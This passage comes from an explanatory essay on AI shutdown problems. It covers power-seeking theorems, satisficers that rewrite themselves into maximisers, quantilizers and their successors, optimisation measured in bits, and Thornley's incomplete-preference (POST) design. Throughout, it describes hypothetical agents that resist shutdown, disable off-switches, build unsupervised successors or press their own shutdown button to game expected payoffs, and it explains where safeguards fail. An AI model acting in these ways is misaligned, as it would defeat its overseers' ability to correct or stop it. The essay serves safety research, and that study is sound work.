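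The proof starts with any utility function that ranks death highest. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives a function that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. No two of these swaps produce the same function, so at least twice as many functions rank a survival outcome highest as rank death highest.

The ratio is two to one because death is one outcome and staying alive leads to two. If a factory agent has one possible future when it is off and can reach 1,000 when it is on, every function that ranks being off highest has 1,000 counterparts that rank something else highest. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the ratio grows this way when the larger set of options contains several copies of the smaller one and when the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.

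"Most" therefore refers only to a count of how many of all the permutations of one utility function favour each side, leaving out ties. The count doesn't show how likely any of these functions is.

### Rules that only look at expected utility

The argument doesn't require the agent to maximise. It requires only that changing the utilities can redirect the agent's choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. They prove the same tendency for any rule that chooses using nothing but the expected utilities of the options, because such a rule can't distinguish a cherry worth 10 from a death worth 10. For the six Pac-Man variants, the counts are:

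| Decision rule | Variants where survival is likelier | Ties | Variants where death is likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 2/3, uniform base | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1, base probability of death 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.10 |

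The first three rows follow from figures in the paper, and the other two apply the same count to quantilizers. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, so it treats 5 and 10 the same. Turner and Tadepalli describe two thirds of the variants as strictly favouring survival under every rule they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer show two such variants and four ties. The theorem still holds because no variant favours death. On average over the six variants, the satisficer survives exactly as often as the maximiser, so satisficing doesn't make the agent more likely to choose death in this example.

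For quantilizers, the paper proves the result only when the base distribution is uniform over the available options. A trusted distribution assigns probabilities to particular plans, and these don't change when the utilities are reassigned among them. In the last row of the table, death has a base probability of 0.98 and each fruit has 0.01, and the quantilizer chooses death with probability at least 0.8 in all six variants. If death stands for shutdown, this is the behaviour the designers want, and it comes from the base distribution.

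A uniform base distribution over outcomes is also very different from random behaviour. If Pac-Man moved at random, the ghost would soon catch him, but if he picked a final state at random and went there, he would usually have to stay alive to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. A designer who chose a uniform distribution over outcomes because it seemed neutral would give the agent a strong tendency to stay on.

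The theorem also covers a rule that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to a target. An aspiration-based agent with one measure and no other criteria would therefore gain no protection from its target. The full design can avoid the theorem's conclusion because its preference for staying close to a default policy depends on which plan the agent follows as well as on the totals.

### From counting to prediction

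In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats the theorems as evidence that power-seeking is more than a hypothesis about future systems, though it stresses that they apply to most reward functions, not all.

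A prediction of this kind needs a probability for each utility function, which counting the functions doesn't provide. Suppose training had a 90% chance of producing one of the two Pac-Man functions that rank death highest. A maximiser would then die 90% of the time, even though four of the six functions favour survival.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a rational agent whose desires are random. He finds that rationality biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. But he concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent will promote its own survival or acquire resources. A critic on LessWrong objected that Gallow's models contain no actions like those, which help an agent by putting it in a better position to pursue its goals later.

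The two sides make different assumptions. Turner's theorems assume an environment where staying on makes more outcomes reachable. If being off and staying on each led to a single outcome, the same count would give even odds, matching Gallow's conclusion. So the argument depends on assumptions about both the environment and how utility functions are sampled. People who write a utility function, or train an agent towards one, don't choose at random among permutations, and few would consider swapping the utility of 100 clips with that of an idle factory.

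The count also depends on whether the utilities belong to actions or to later outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts near a ladder and can choose among five actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down. If each action has its own utility and the agent takes the best one, climbing down is best in only one fifth of the permutations, so the agent usually dies. If the utilities belong to later outcomes, the agent usually climbs down, because it has to be alive to reach most of them. Turner and Tadepalli think an agent is less worrying, but also less useful, if people can redirect it only between immediate actions.

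An agent also has to be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, couldn't get out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in the reward could redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods generally produce agents that are easier to redirect. If so, the fact that a weak agent doesn't resist shutdown is little evidence that a stronger one trained the same way won't.

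Turner has since become more doubtful about what the theorems imply for trained agents. According to a note in the 2022 paper, reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. He later wrote that both power-seeking papers mistakenly treat reward as the agent's target, the first very strongly and the second less so. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argues against prominent counting arguments for the claim that training will produce deceptive AI, and says the alignment field is partly founded on confused ideas. In his thesis, he put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but by September 2024 he was less pessimistic about technical alignment.

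An agent also won't necessarily pursue what would help it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Turner and Tadepalli connect the two by assuming that the agent's choices follow from expected utility, or that changing the reward redirects what it learns. We would have to check whether either assumption holds for each real system.

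These objections make the theorems weak evidence that a trained agent will resist shutdown, but they don't show that satisficing makes an agent accept it. A utility threshold gives an agent no reason to prefer being shut down, whichever utility functions agents are likely to have.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

A mild agent may not stay mild if it can rewrite itself or build other agents. Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a self-improving satisficer has an easy way to meet its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument relies on an inequality:

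*E*[*U* | an agent that maximises *U* exists] ≥ *E*[*U* | an agent that satisfices *U* exists]

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and letting the maximiser make the remaining decisions. This is easier than following the plan when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others penalise the agent for being a maximiser.

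The title overstates the conclusion. As several commenters pointed out, a satisficer that can already meet its target has no need to change. The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is also good enough, so the satisficer has no reason to reject it. In the original factory, "write a clip maximiser and give it control of the factory" would be an acceptable plan, along with B, C, D and E.

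Sometimes a satisficer does need to become a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB described Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, which makes its expected total 9. Sally therefore has to turn herself into a maximiser before the show to meet her target.

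Another commenter replied that Sally could avoid the rewrite if she chose a complete strategy in advance and stuck to it. She would still have to refuse the 9 clips, as a maximiser would. But if several strategies met her target, she could choose any of them, so she wouldn't always act like a maximiser.

A different objection was that the target should be part of the utility function. If an agent gets utility 1 for ending up with between 8 and 11 clips and 0 otherwise, it has good reason not to become a clip maximiser, which would overshoot. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The upper limit rules out a successor that makes as many clips as it can, but not one that disables the off-switch to make sure it ends up with exactly 10.

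Armstrong had also tried and failed to define a satisficer that keeps meeting its target over time. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it gets there, because it will then receive no more information that could lower its estimate. Such an agent would shut down readily, but it would do so when it reached the threshold rather than when someone asked.

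A satisficer that can't edit its own code could build a maximiser instead. One commenter warned that the maximiser might keep gathering resources unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. Switching off the satisficer would then achieve very little.

### Successors of a quantilizer

Taylor's design addresses this problem. MIRI explains that maximising can be an effective way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer is unlikely to delegate to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. If trusted managers hand the factory over to a maximiser once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so at most once in 10,000.

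But delegation might not be rare. Managers already buy scheduling software that maximises output, and the trusted distribution may not separate an ordinary scheduling program from a dangerous maximiser. If 5% of managers would install whichever optimiser seemed likely to make the most clips, and doing so scored highest, the quantilizer would install it half the time.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant raise a different problem in *Embedded Agency*. They doubt that quantilizers "tile", or build successors that use the same decision rule. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its proxy utility counts paperclips, and a successor that ignores the base distribution may make more of them.

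Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires wouldn't help here, because the fraction *q* and the base distribution aren't among the agent's desires. The agent could keep its desire for clips while changing how it chooses between plans. Even goal preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

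Taylor's answer is compatible with Demski and Garrabrant's doubt, because a quantilizer that doesn't value restraint in its successors may still be very unlikely to draw a plan that abandons restraint. The limit on harm can include everything a successor does later, as long as the base distribution's average harm includes the later effects of the agents that people build. This is an advantage over utility indifference, which puts no limit on how bad a successor's response to shutdown can be. But the limit covers only successors that the quantilizer creates through plans drawn from the base distribution, so it doesn't apply if part of the planning software rewrites itself during the search.

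Restraint can also weaken if every successor is a quantilizer. Suppose each generation uses *q* = 0.1 and treats its predecessor's behaviour as the trusted distribution. The chance of choosing E is 0.001 in the first generation, 0.01 in the second, 0.1 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The chance would stay at 0.001 if every generation used the original human distribution, but the proxy utility gives the agent no reason to build its successors that way.

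## How much optimisation a hard task requires

A smaller *q* loosens the limit on a quantilizer's harm, and a hard task may need a very small *q*. Suppose the designers ask the factory agent for 10,000 clips instead of 100. Only plan E, seizing factories, makes that many, and its base probability is 0.0001. The agent almost always fails with *q* = 0.4, and with *q* = 0.0001 it always succeeds, but by carrying out the one harmful plan. How useful mild optimisation is therefore depends on how small a *q* the task needs.

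### Counting optimisation in bits

A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 discards the worse half of the base distribution, which is one bit of selection. Each further halving of *q* adds a bit, so a quantilizer applies at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. That is 3.3 bits for *q* = 0.1 and 13.3 for *q* = 0.0001.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen points out that this measure matches Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation power, the number of times an agent can halve the space of options. It also resembles Kosoy's measure of intelligence, which is based on the share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent. By this measure, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 that draws on human behaviour is roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand. Gillen warns readers not to rely on the comparison.

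A quantilizer with *n* bits of selection also performs about as well as a perfect optimiser limited to strategies that can be written in *n* bits.

1. Let a fixed program generate a long list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2<sup>*n*</sup> is in the top 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the first of these usually appears somewhere around position 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Writing down its position takes about *n* bits. The optimiser can therefore name a strategy as good as those the quantilizer draws from, and pick it or something better.
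2. Let the base distribution favour short descriptions, so that a strategy *n* bits long has a probability of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. A quantilizer with a *q* that small keeps only this strategy and any that score at least as high. It therefore does at least as well as the optimiser's best *n*-bit strategy.

Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, which includes the length of the program that generates the list. If that program has to contain a model of human behaviour, the constant could be far larger than *n*.

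Equal performance doesn't imply equal harm, so some people are wrong to take the argument to show that quantilizers are no better than an AI confined to very short messages. MIRI's researchers had already found that kind of confinement unsatisfactory. Three bits are enough to name any of the factory's five plans, so an optimiser limited to three-bit messages picks E every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 also uses three bits, but it picks E only 8 times in 10,000. "Seize the factories" is a short instruction that trusted managers almost never follow, and the quantilizer is safer because it measures plans by how rarely those managers follow them rather than by their length.

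### A task that needs 30 bits

Suppose that the plans which solve some problem have a total base probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about one in a billion, and that the proxy ranks all of them above the plans that fail. The next table gives the agent's chance of success. It also gives the limit on its chance of causing a catastrophe, for two assumptions about how often the base distribution causes one:

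| *q* | Bits | Chance of success | Limit on catastrophe, base chance 10<sup>−12</sup> | Limit on catastrophe, base chance 10<sup>−9</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>−10</sup> | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 20 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 2<sup>−25</sup> | 25 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 2<sup>−30</sup> | 30 | 1 | 0.001 | none |

To succeed reliably, the agent needs a *q* of about 2<sup>−30</sup>, which multiplies the limit on harm by about a billion. If the base chance of catastrophe is 10<sup>−12</sup>, the agent's chance is at most about 0.001. If the base chance is 10<sup>−9</sup>, the limit is about 1.07, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

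Running a milder agent many times doesn't lower the bound on total risk. With *q* = 2<sup>−20</sup>, the agent needs about a thousand attempts to get one success. Each attempt carries a risk of up to one in a million, so the total risk is again up to 0.001.

These worst cases occur only if the catastrophic plans are also plans that work. If the base chance of catastrophe is 10<sup>−12</sup>, catastrophic plans make up at most a thousandth of the working plans' probability. If it is 10<sup>−9</sup>, they could make up anywhere from none of it to all of it. The quantilizer's designers can't tell what the share is, because the theorem uses only the average.

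Experiments have not come near this range. The smallest fraction Carey tested was 0.01, which is under 7 bits. Even picking a single run from his largest set of demonstrations, the 3,835 runs of the one-legged robot, would be under 12 bits.

### Whether useful tasks are that hard

Yudkowsky thinks the tasks that matter most require a lot of optimisation. He expects that once one group can build an AI with general human abilities, others will follow within months or a couple of years, and one of them will destroy the world unless somebody prevents it. The first group would therefore have to use its system to stop the rest. He wants it to do this through the least dangerous act that would work, but argues that even this act must be beyond unaided people. Otherwise they could do it now, and he knows of nothing they could do now that would be enough. If he is right, plans that work are very improbable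 under any distribution of ordinary human behaviour.

He has also estimated a 75% probability that any agent capable enough to affect humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. This estimate is about how such an agent comes to exist, and doesn't address how hard the finished agent has to search on a given task.

Taylor posed as an open question how an organisation could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce the risk of human extinction, and what capabilities this would take. Arbital gives a related reason for doubt. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable on the current course, a quantilizer would aim for something that falls short of them, because its restraint applies to all improbable outcomes, good or bad.

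A finite task can also be dangerous. The critic who considered quantilization a dead end gave this reason, telling the SatisfIA project that a few trillion paperclips could bring an agent into conflict with people. The request for 10,000 clips poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because every plan that satisfies it involves seizing factories. When success requires harm, no choice of *q* can prevent the harm without preventing success, so the designers have to change the task.

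Yudkowsky's argument depends on his forecast about competing groups. Somebody who wants an agent for a narrower purpose can reject the forecast, but then has to estimate how many bits of optimisation that purpose requires. Several methods can reduce the number of bits or make a large amount of optimisation safer.

### A better base distribution

The number of bits of optimisation required depends on the base distribution as much as on the task. If experts would find a working plan once in a thousand attempts, an agent that uses their behaviour as its base distribution needs about 10 bits. If the base chance of catastrophe is 10<sup>−9</sup>, the agent's chance of causing one is then at most about one in a million.

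But experts may also be better at causing catastrophes. Reducing the optimisation required from 30 bits to 10 makes working plans about a million times as probable. If catastrophic plans become more probable by the same factor, their probability under the base distribution rises from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup>, and the guaranteed upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is still about 1, which rules out nothing. A new distribution helps only if it raises the probability of success by a larger factor than the probability of disaster. Jermyn worries that prompting a language model to imitate an exceptionally capable biologist might not meet this condition.

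A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested reaching superhuman ability gradually. Developers would ask the model for the work of a pretty good biologist, train it on the results, and repeat the process as the standard for "pretty good" rose. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for a superhuman biologist at once, but didn't find it very comforting, since there could be a continuous path from a median human to a dangerous model. Three rounds that each select the best thousandth apply about 30 bits of optimisation relative to the original human distribution.

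An imperfect imitator can make an easy task look hard. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post about training approximate quantilizers, considers a human and an AI that can both solve Sudoku, but the AI can't do it the way the human would, so it might predict the human's digits badly. If it gave the correct digit a probability of one half in each of 50 empty cells, the correct grid would have a base probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>. Selecting that grid would take 50 bits of optimisation, even though it is harmless and the human would nearly always have filled it in correctly.

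### Dividing the task into checked steps

Suppose the 30-bit task has three stages, and an ordinary attempt at each stage succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The agent could quantilize each stage at 2<sup>−10</sup>, with people checking the result before the next stage begins. It would need about 3,000 draws from the base distribution in total, instead of a billion.

If a catastrophe can come only from a single stage, with a base chance of 10<sup>−12</sup> in each stage, the limit for the whole task is about 3 in a billion, compared with 0.001 for the undivided task. If it can come from a combination of stages that each look normal, the three stages' factors multiply and the limit is again a billion times the base chance. The method therefore assumes that danger shows up within a stage, and that people can recognise a good intermediate result before seeing the final one.

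Small steps can add up to strong optimisation. An adviser that improves a little on each of a chess player's moves will play much better than the player, though not as well as an unrestricted engine. If it picks each move from the better half of the player's likely moves, it applies one bit of optimisation per move, or 40 bits over 40 moves. In chess this is harmless because no sequence of legal moves does damage outside the game.

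The checks also add to the total. If human reviewers approve one plan in eight, approved plans can be eight times as probable as they were before review, which adds three bits. This selection helps if the reviewers catch what is wrong with the plans, but it also favours any plans that pass by misleading them.

Gillen proposes a planner that quantilizes in steps without assuming that harm stays within a step. It draws each action conditional on the earlier ones, so the finished plan has the same probability as if the agent had drawn it whole. This keeps the guarantee against harmful combinations of actions, but the plan still takes 30 bits of optimisation in total, so the limit on harm is still multiplied by a billion. A commenter doubted that a planner could do this without approximation, because plans rarely split into parts whose probabilities it can calculate exactly.

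### Targeted impact

Taylor's 2015 paper includes a variant called targeted-impact quantilization. According to MIRI, the designers require the agent to have a low impact only in a restricted domain that they specify, and this may bring disproportionately more of the benefits of maximising than of its drawbacks. For the factory, the domain might be the town's water supply and the off-switch, while the agent can change production freely.

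Jermyn couldn't see how this escapes the trade-off, because the algorithm and the condition it has to meet seemed to him the same as an ordinary quantilizer's. He asked readers to explain what he had missed, but no one did in the comments under his post.

This can be read as changing the guarantee without changing the agent. Suppose the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>, but damages the chosen domain with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>. At 30 bits, the designers know that the domain is safe with probability at least about 0.999, but have no guarantee for the rest of the world. That could be worth having if the domain covers whatever they most need to protect. However, the agent can still multiply the probability of harm by about a billion, and the designers now have to specify in advance where harm would matter, which the original theorem didn't require.

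### Setting *q* from the quality of the proxy

Gillen argues that designers can't sensibly choose *q* by setting a limit on harm, because they don't know the harm function or how much harm is too much. But they may know how reliable the proxy is, and could use that to decide how hard the agent optimises.

The simplest version uses Taylor's guarantee, which is the quantilizer's average proxy utility minus *k*/*q*. Here *k* is the proxy's average error over the base distribution. When the proxy is accurate, *k* is small, so the best *q* can be small too.

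Gillen replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution *φ* over utility functions, which the agent might learn from labelled examples of people doing tasks well and badly. He assumes a generalisation bound, a number *B* that limits the average error of what the agent has learned on new cases of the same kind. The error here is −log *φ*, which is large when *φ* gives the true utility of a plan a low density. With a constant *C* added to keep it from going negative, the error can take the place of harm in Taylor's theorem:

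average error of the agent's plans + *C* ≤ (*B* + *C*) / *q*

Many utility functions are consistent with this limit, and the smaller *q* is, the more of them there are. The agent chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst-case result across these functions. Sometimes this distribution is an ordinary quantilizer. In other cases it also leaves out the highest-scoring plans, because their estimates are too noisy.

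The agent never updates *φ* while it is working, so it can't become certain about what people want. Gillen has narrow jobs in mind, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem for alignment researchers. He thinks it is much easier for an agent to learn to be unsure about anything unlike its training data than to learn human values.

Designers can estimate *B* from examples held out from training or take it from learning theory, but theoretical bounds tend to be loose. In Gillen's example, the theoretical bound on a handwritten-digit classifier's error is about 16%, while its estimated true error is 1.8%. If a proxy for utilities between 0 and 1 had an average error of 0.16, Taylor's formula could guarantee a positive result only for *q* above 0.16, which means less than 3 bits of optimisation. An average error of 0.018 would allow almost 6 bits.

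For the 30-bit task, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the guarantee is positive only if *k* is below 2<sup>−30</sup>. If each error is all or nothing, the designers would have to test about 3 billion ordinary plans and find no mistakes to establish this with even 95% confidence. An agent that followed the rule would do nothing if it had that option. The proposal is a sound way to decide how much optimisation a proxy can withstand, but it will usually show that the proxy can't withstand as much as a very hard task requires.

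It also assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the agent's base plans. The worst case may also not be the right one to plan for. A commenter noted that almost any way of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some adversary, so the choice depends on which adversary resembles the real problem. Gillen answers that optimisation selects for plans the proxy overrates, so the limit becomes more accurate as *q* approaches 0.

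*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) derives a similar relation for a penalty. Its agent maximises utility minus *λ* times a warning signal from overseers, and can always fall back on a safe baseline action. No harmful action wins if *λ* is at least:

largest possible gain over the baseline / weakest warning for any harmful action

Suppose the factory's baseline is the usual routine and the overseers' warning about E is 0.5. If actions are scored by clips, E gains 999,910, so *λ* has to be about 2 million to rule it out. The better schedule gains only 15 clips, so a warning of 0.00001 is then enough to rule it out too. If actions are scored by the chance of making 100 clips, *λ* has to be just 1.6, and the better schedule is ruled out only by a warning above about 0.47. No value of *λ* rules out a harmful action that the overseers give no warning about.

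### The temptation to lower *q*

Designers can always get more out of the agent by reducing the value they settled on. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the 30-bit task, each extra bit doubles the chance of success. If the base chance of catastrophe is 10<sup>−9</sup>, the agent causes a catastrophe at most about 3% of the time at 25 bits, but could cause one every time at 30. A developer could easily run the agent a dozen times at 25 bits without seeing a catastrophe.

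A commenter on Gillen's post argued that, with both his design and Taylor's, developers will always be tempted to optimise a little more, the extra damage will seem small, and they will find the threshold only after crossing it. The commenter concluded that developers would have to coordinate on a limit. Gillen agreed that his design restricts capabilities in a way people will want to bypass, but hoped they would be slower to tamper with a value that comes from a theorem than with one somebody picked by hand. That hope is weak, because a developer who wants a smaller *q* can get it from the theorem by making more optimistic assumptions about the proxy.

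Competition may also lead developers to skip quantilizers altogether. Jermyn doubts that they are worth the computation they require, which doubles with every bit of optimisation. A commenter replied that developers might avoid this computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, if someone had first solved the safety problem.

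## Incomplete preferences: agents that do not compare short and long runs

Quantilizers, KL penalties and aspiration sets all limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. Elliott Thornley's design instead removes the agent's preferences between runs of different lengths. The agent may want paperclips as much as any maximiser does, but it has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, however many paperclips each produces. This design gives up completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

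In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent, up to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths.

The design responds to his theorem that an agent will try to influence its shutdown button if it prefers one result of the button to the other. In his fact-finding example, a POST agent lacks a preference in all 36 pairs of runs, while an agent with complete preferences could lack one in at most 6.

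Thornley regards POST as a third line of defence. The first two are training an agent to want what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown. He thinks both are hard to instil because they depend on complicated human judgements, such as that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early one by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. POST depends only on how long a run lasts, which trainers can measure. It is also meant to work when the agent's preferences among runs of the same length are badly wrong.

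### Gaps and ties

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it choose that option every time. If it has a preferential gap, it keeps choosing at random after at least some improvements. Suppose the factory agent chooses at random between a short run with 50 clips and a long run with 90. If the long run is improved to 91 clips, an indifferent agent would always choose it. A POST agent would still choose at random, although it would always choose 91 clips over 90 if both runs were long.

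No utility function can represent this pattern, because the short run would need the same utility as both the long run with 90 clips and the long run with 91, and those two must have different utilities. Thornley still thinks the pattern is ordinary. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

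A person's preferential gap between two options disappears if one of them improves or worsens enough. Thornley, for example, would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. A POST agent's gap between a short run and a long run remains however many clips each contains, so it would choose at random between a short run with 50 clips and a long run with a million.

### From runs to gambles

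An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be useless. Thornley answers that a capable agent never chooses between a guaranteed short run and a guaranteed long one. It chooses between lotteries that each give every run length some probability. For example, resisting shutdown might mean a 1% chance of being shut down early, and allowing it a 99% chance.

Thornley concludes that a competent agent never gives any run length a probability of exactly zero. If an agent updates its probabilities in the standard way, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An agent that had ruled out some length would therefore keep betting against it at any odds, even after overwhelming evidence that the run would have that length.

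He then needs a condition for comparing such lotteries, which he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Write two options as:

*X* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> + …

*Y* = *q*<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>*Y*<sub>2</sub> + …

*X*<sub>1</sub> is what the agent gets from *X* if the run has the first possible length, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of that length under *X*, and so on. Suppose the agent has no preference among *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and the rest, each *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is at least as good as the matching *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and at least one is better. Then the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, whatever the probabilities are.

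In Thornley's illustration, an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by a spinning wheel, and the server will bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay. Thornley expects training to produce the same behaviour in agents, because trainers would correct a coffee-fetching robot that wasted money bribing the barista to favour one of two identical cups.

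For an indifferent agent, the condition follows from ordinary expected utility reasoning. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, it is a further assumption, and much of the proposal depends on it. The condition implies what Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between run lengths.

His own example has two options and two run lengths:

| Option | Chance of a short run | Clips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Clips in a long run | Expected clips |
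|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one clip at the start but makes a long run much more likely. An agent that maximises expected clips resists, because it expects 1.8 clips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 clip instead of 0 in a short run and 3 instead of 2 in a long run, so it always allows shutdown. With more options, a neutral agent still never resists when resisting is worse for it at one run length and better at no other, since Thornley again assumes that it never picks an option if it prefers another.

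He thinks this covers almost every case, because resistance nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. For the same reason, the agent won't use up resources to get itself switched off.

Neutrality doesn't make an agent mild. If disabling the off-switch in plan E takes effort that could have made 1,000 clips, a neutral agent would rather seize the factories and leave the switch working, because it then gets 1,000 more clips however long the run lasts. People could still turn it off if they noticed in time.

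### Where the protection runs out

An agent can block its shutdown button without devoting any resources to blocking it. Thornley imagines one that builds its paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

The guarantee also seems to require a switch that works without the agent's help. Suppose people ask an agent to stop itself. Sending the stop command would make a short run more likely, but it would take a moment that the agent could use to make clips. A neutral agent would not give up clips to make a short run more likely, so it would carry on working. For the same reason, it would not repair a broken shutdown button, though Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to do so. Thornley says he is aiming only at shutdown, not at the rest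 of corrigibility.

A harder problem arises when the length of a run is evidence about something else. Thornley changes his example so that an agent that resists and survives treats this as evidence that it is powerful, and expects 10 clips from a long run instead of 2. Resisting is now worse than not resisting in a short run (0 clips against 1) but better in a long one (10 against 3), so Neutrality no longer determines the choice.

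He gives several reasons not to worry much about this. Surviving without resisting is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that people will let it work. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of the agent's power than surviving after a strong one, so the agent would prefer feeble attempts, which rarely succeed. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The evidence also matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities, and people can increase what the agent loses by resisting.

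These replies don't obviously cover the coin toss that defeated utility indifference. Suppose the agent makes 10 clips in a long run if a coin lands heads, none in a long run if it lands tails, and none in a short run. If the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it has a long run only when the coin lands heads, so its long runs average 10 clips instead of 5. Its short runs are no worse. If building the arm takes no resources, Neutrality requires the agent to build it, and the agent then causes its own shutdown on tails to raise the expected number of clips in its long runs.

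Successor agents are another weak point. Thornley observes that an agent can easily make exact copies of itself, which would also be neutral. Making a capable successor that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. A reply in the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a forum write-up of experiments on the proposal, concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. If building them looks good enough at every run length, a POST agent will do so, though it won't sacrifice anything to hide them. The factory agent could also avoid the training process by buying scheduling software that someone else has trained.

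### Money pumps

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the factory agent holds a ticket for a long run with 105 clips, and a trader makes it three offers:

1. Swap the ticket for a short run with 50 clips. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Swap the short run for a long run with 90 clips. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
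3. Swap that for the original long run with 105 clips, for a fee of 5 clips. The agent prefers 100 clips to 90, so it accepts.

The agent has paid 5 clips for a ticket it already had. If it decides each of the first two swaps by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time, and the trader can try again. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued from cases like this that capable agents will come to have complete preferences, since an agent that foresees the loss has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

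In his forum post *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that the agent needs only a rule against choosing any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the long run with 105 clips, the agent refuses the one with 90 and keeps the short run. It ends up with either the original ticket or the short run, which it doesn't consider worse, and its preferences remain incomplete. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states a rule of this kind formally and proves that an agent can follow it without pursuing a plan that is worse than another available one.

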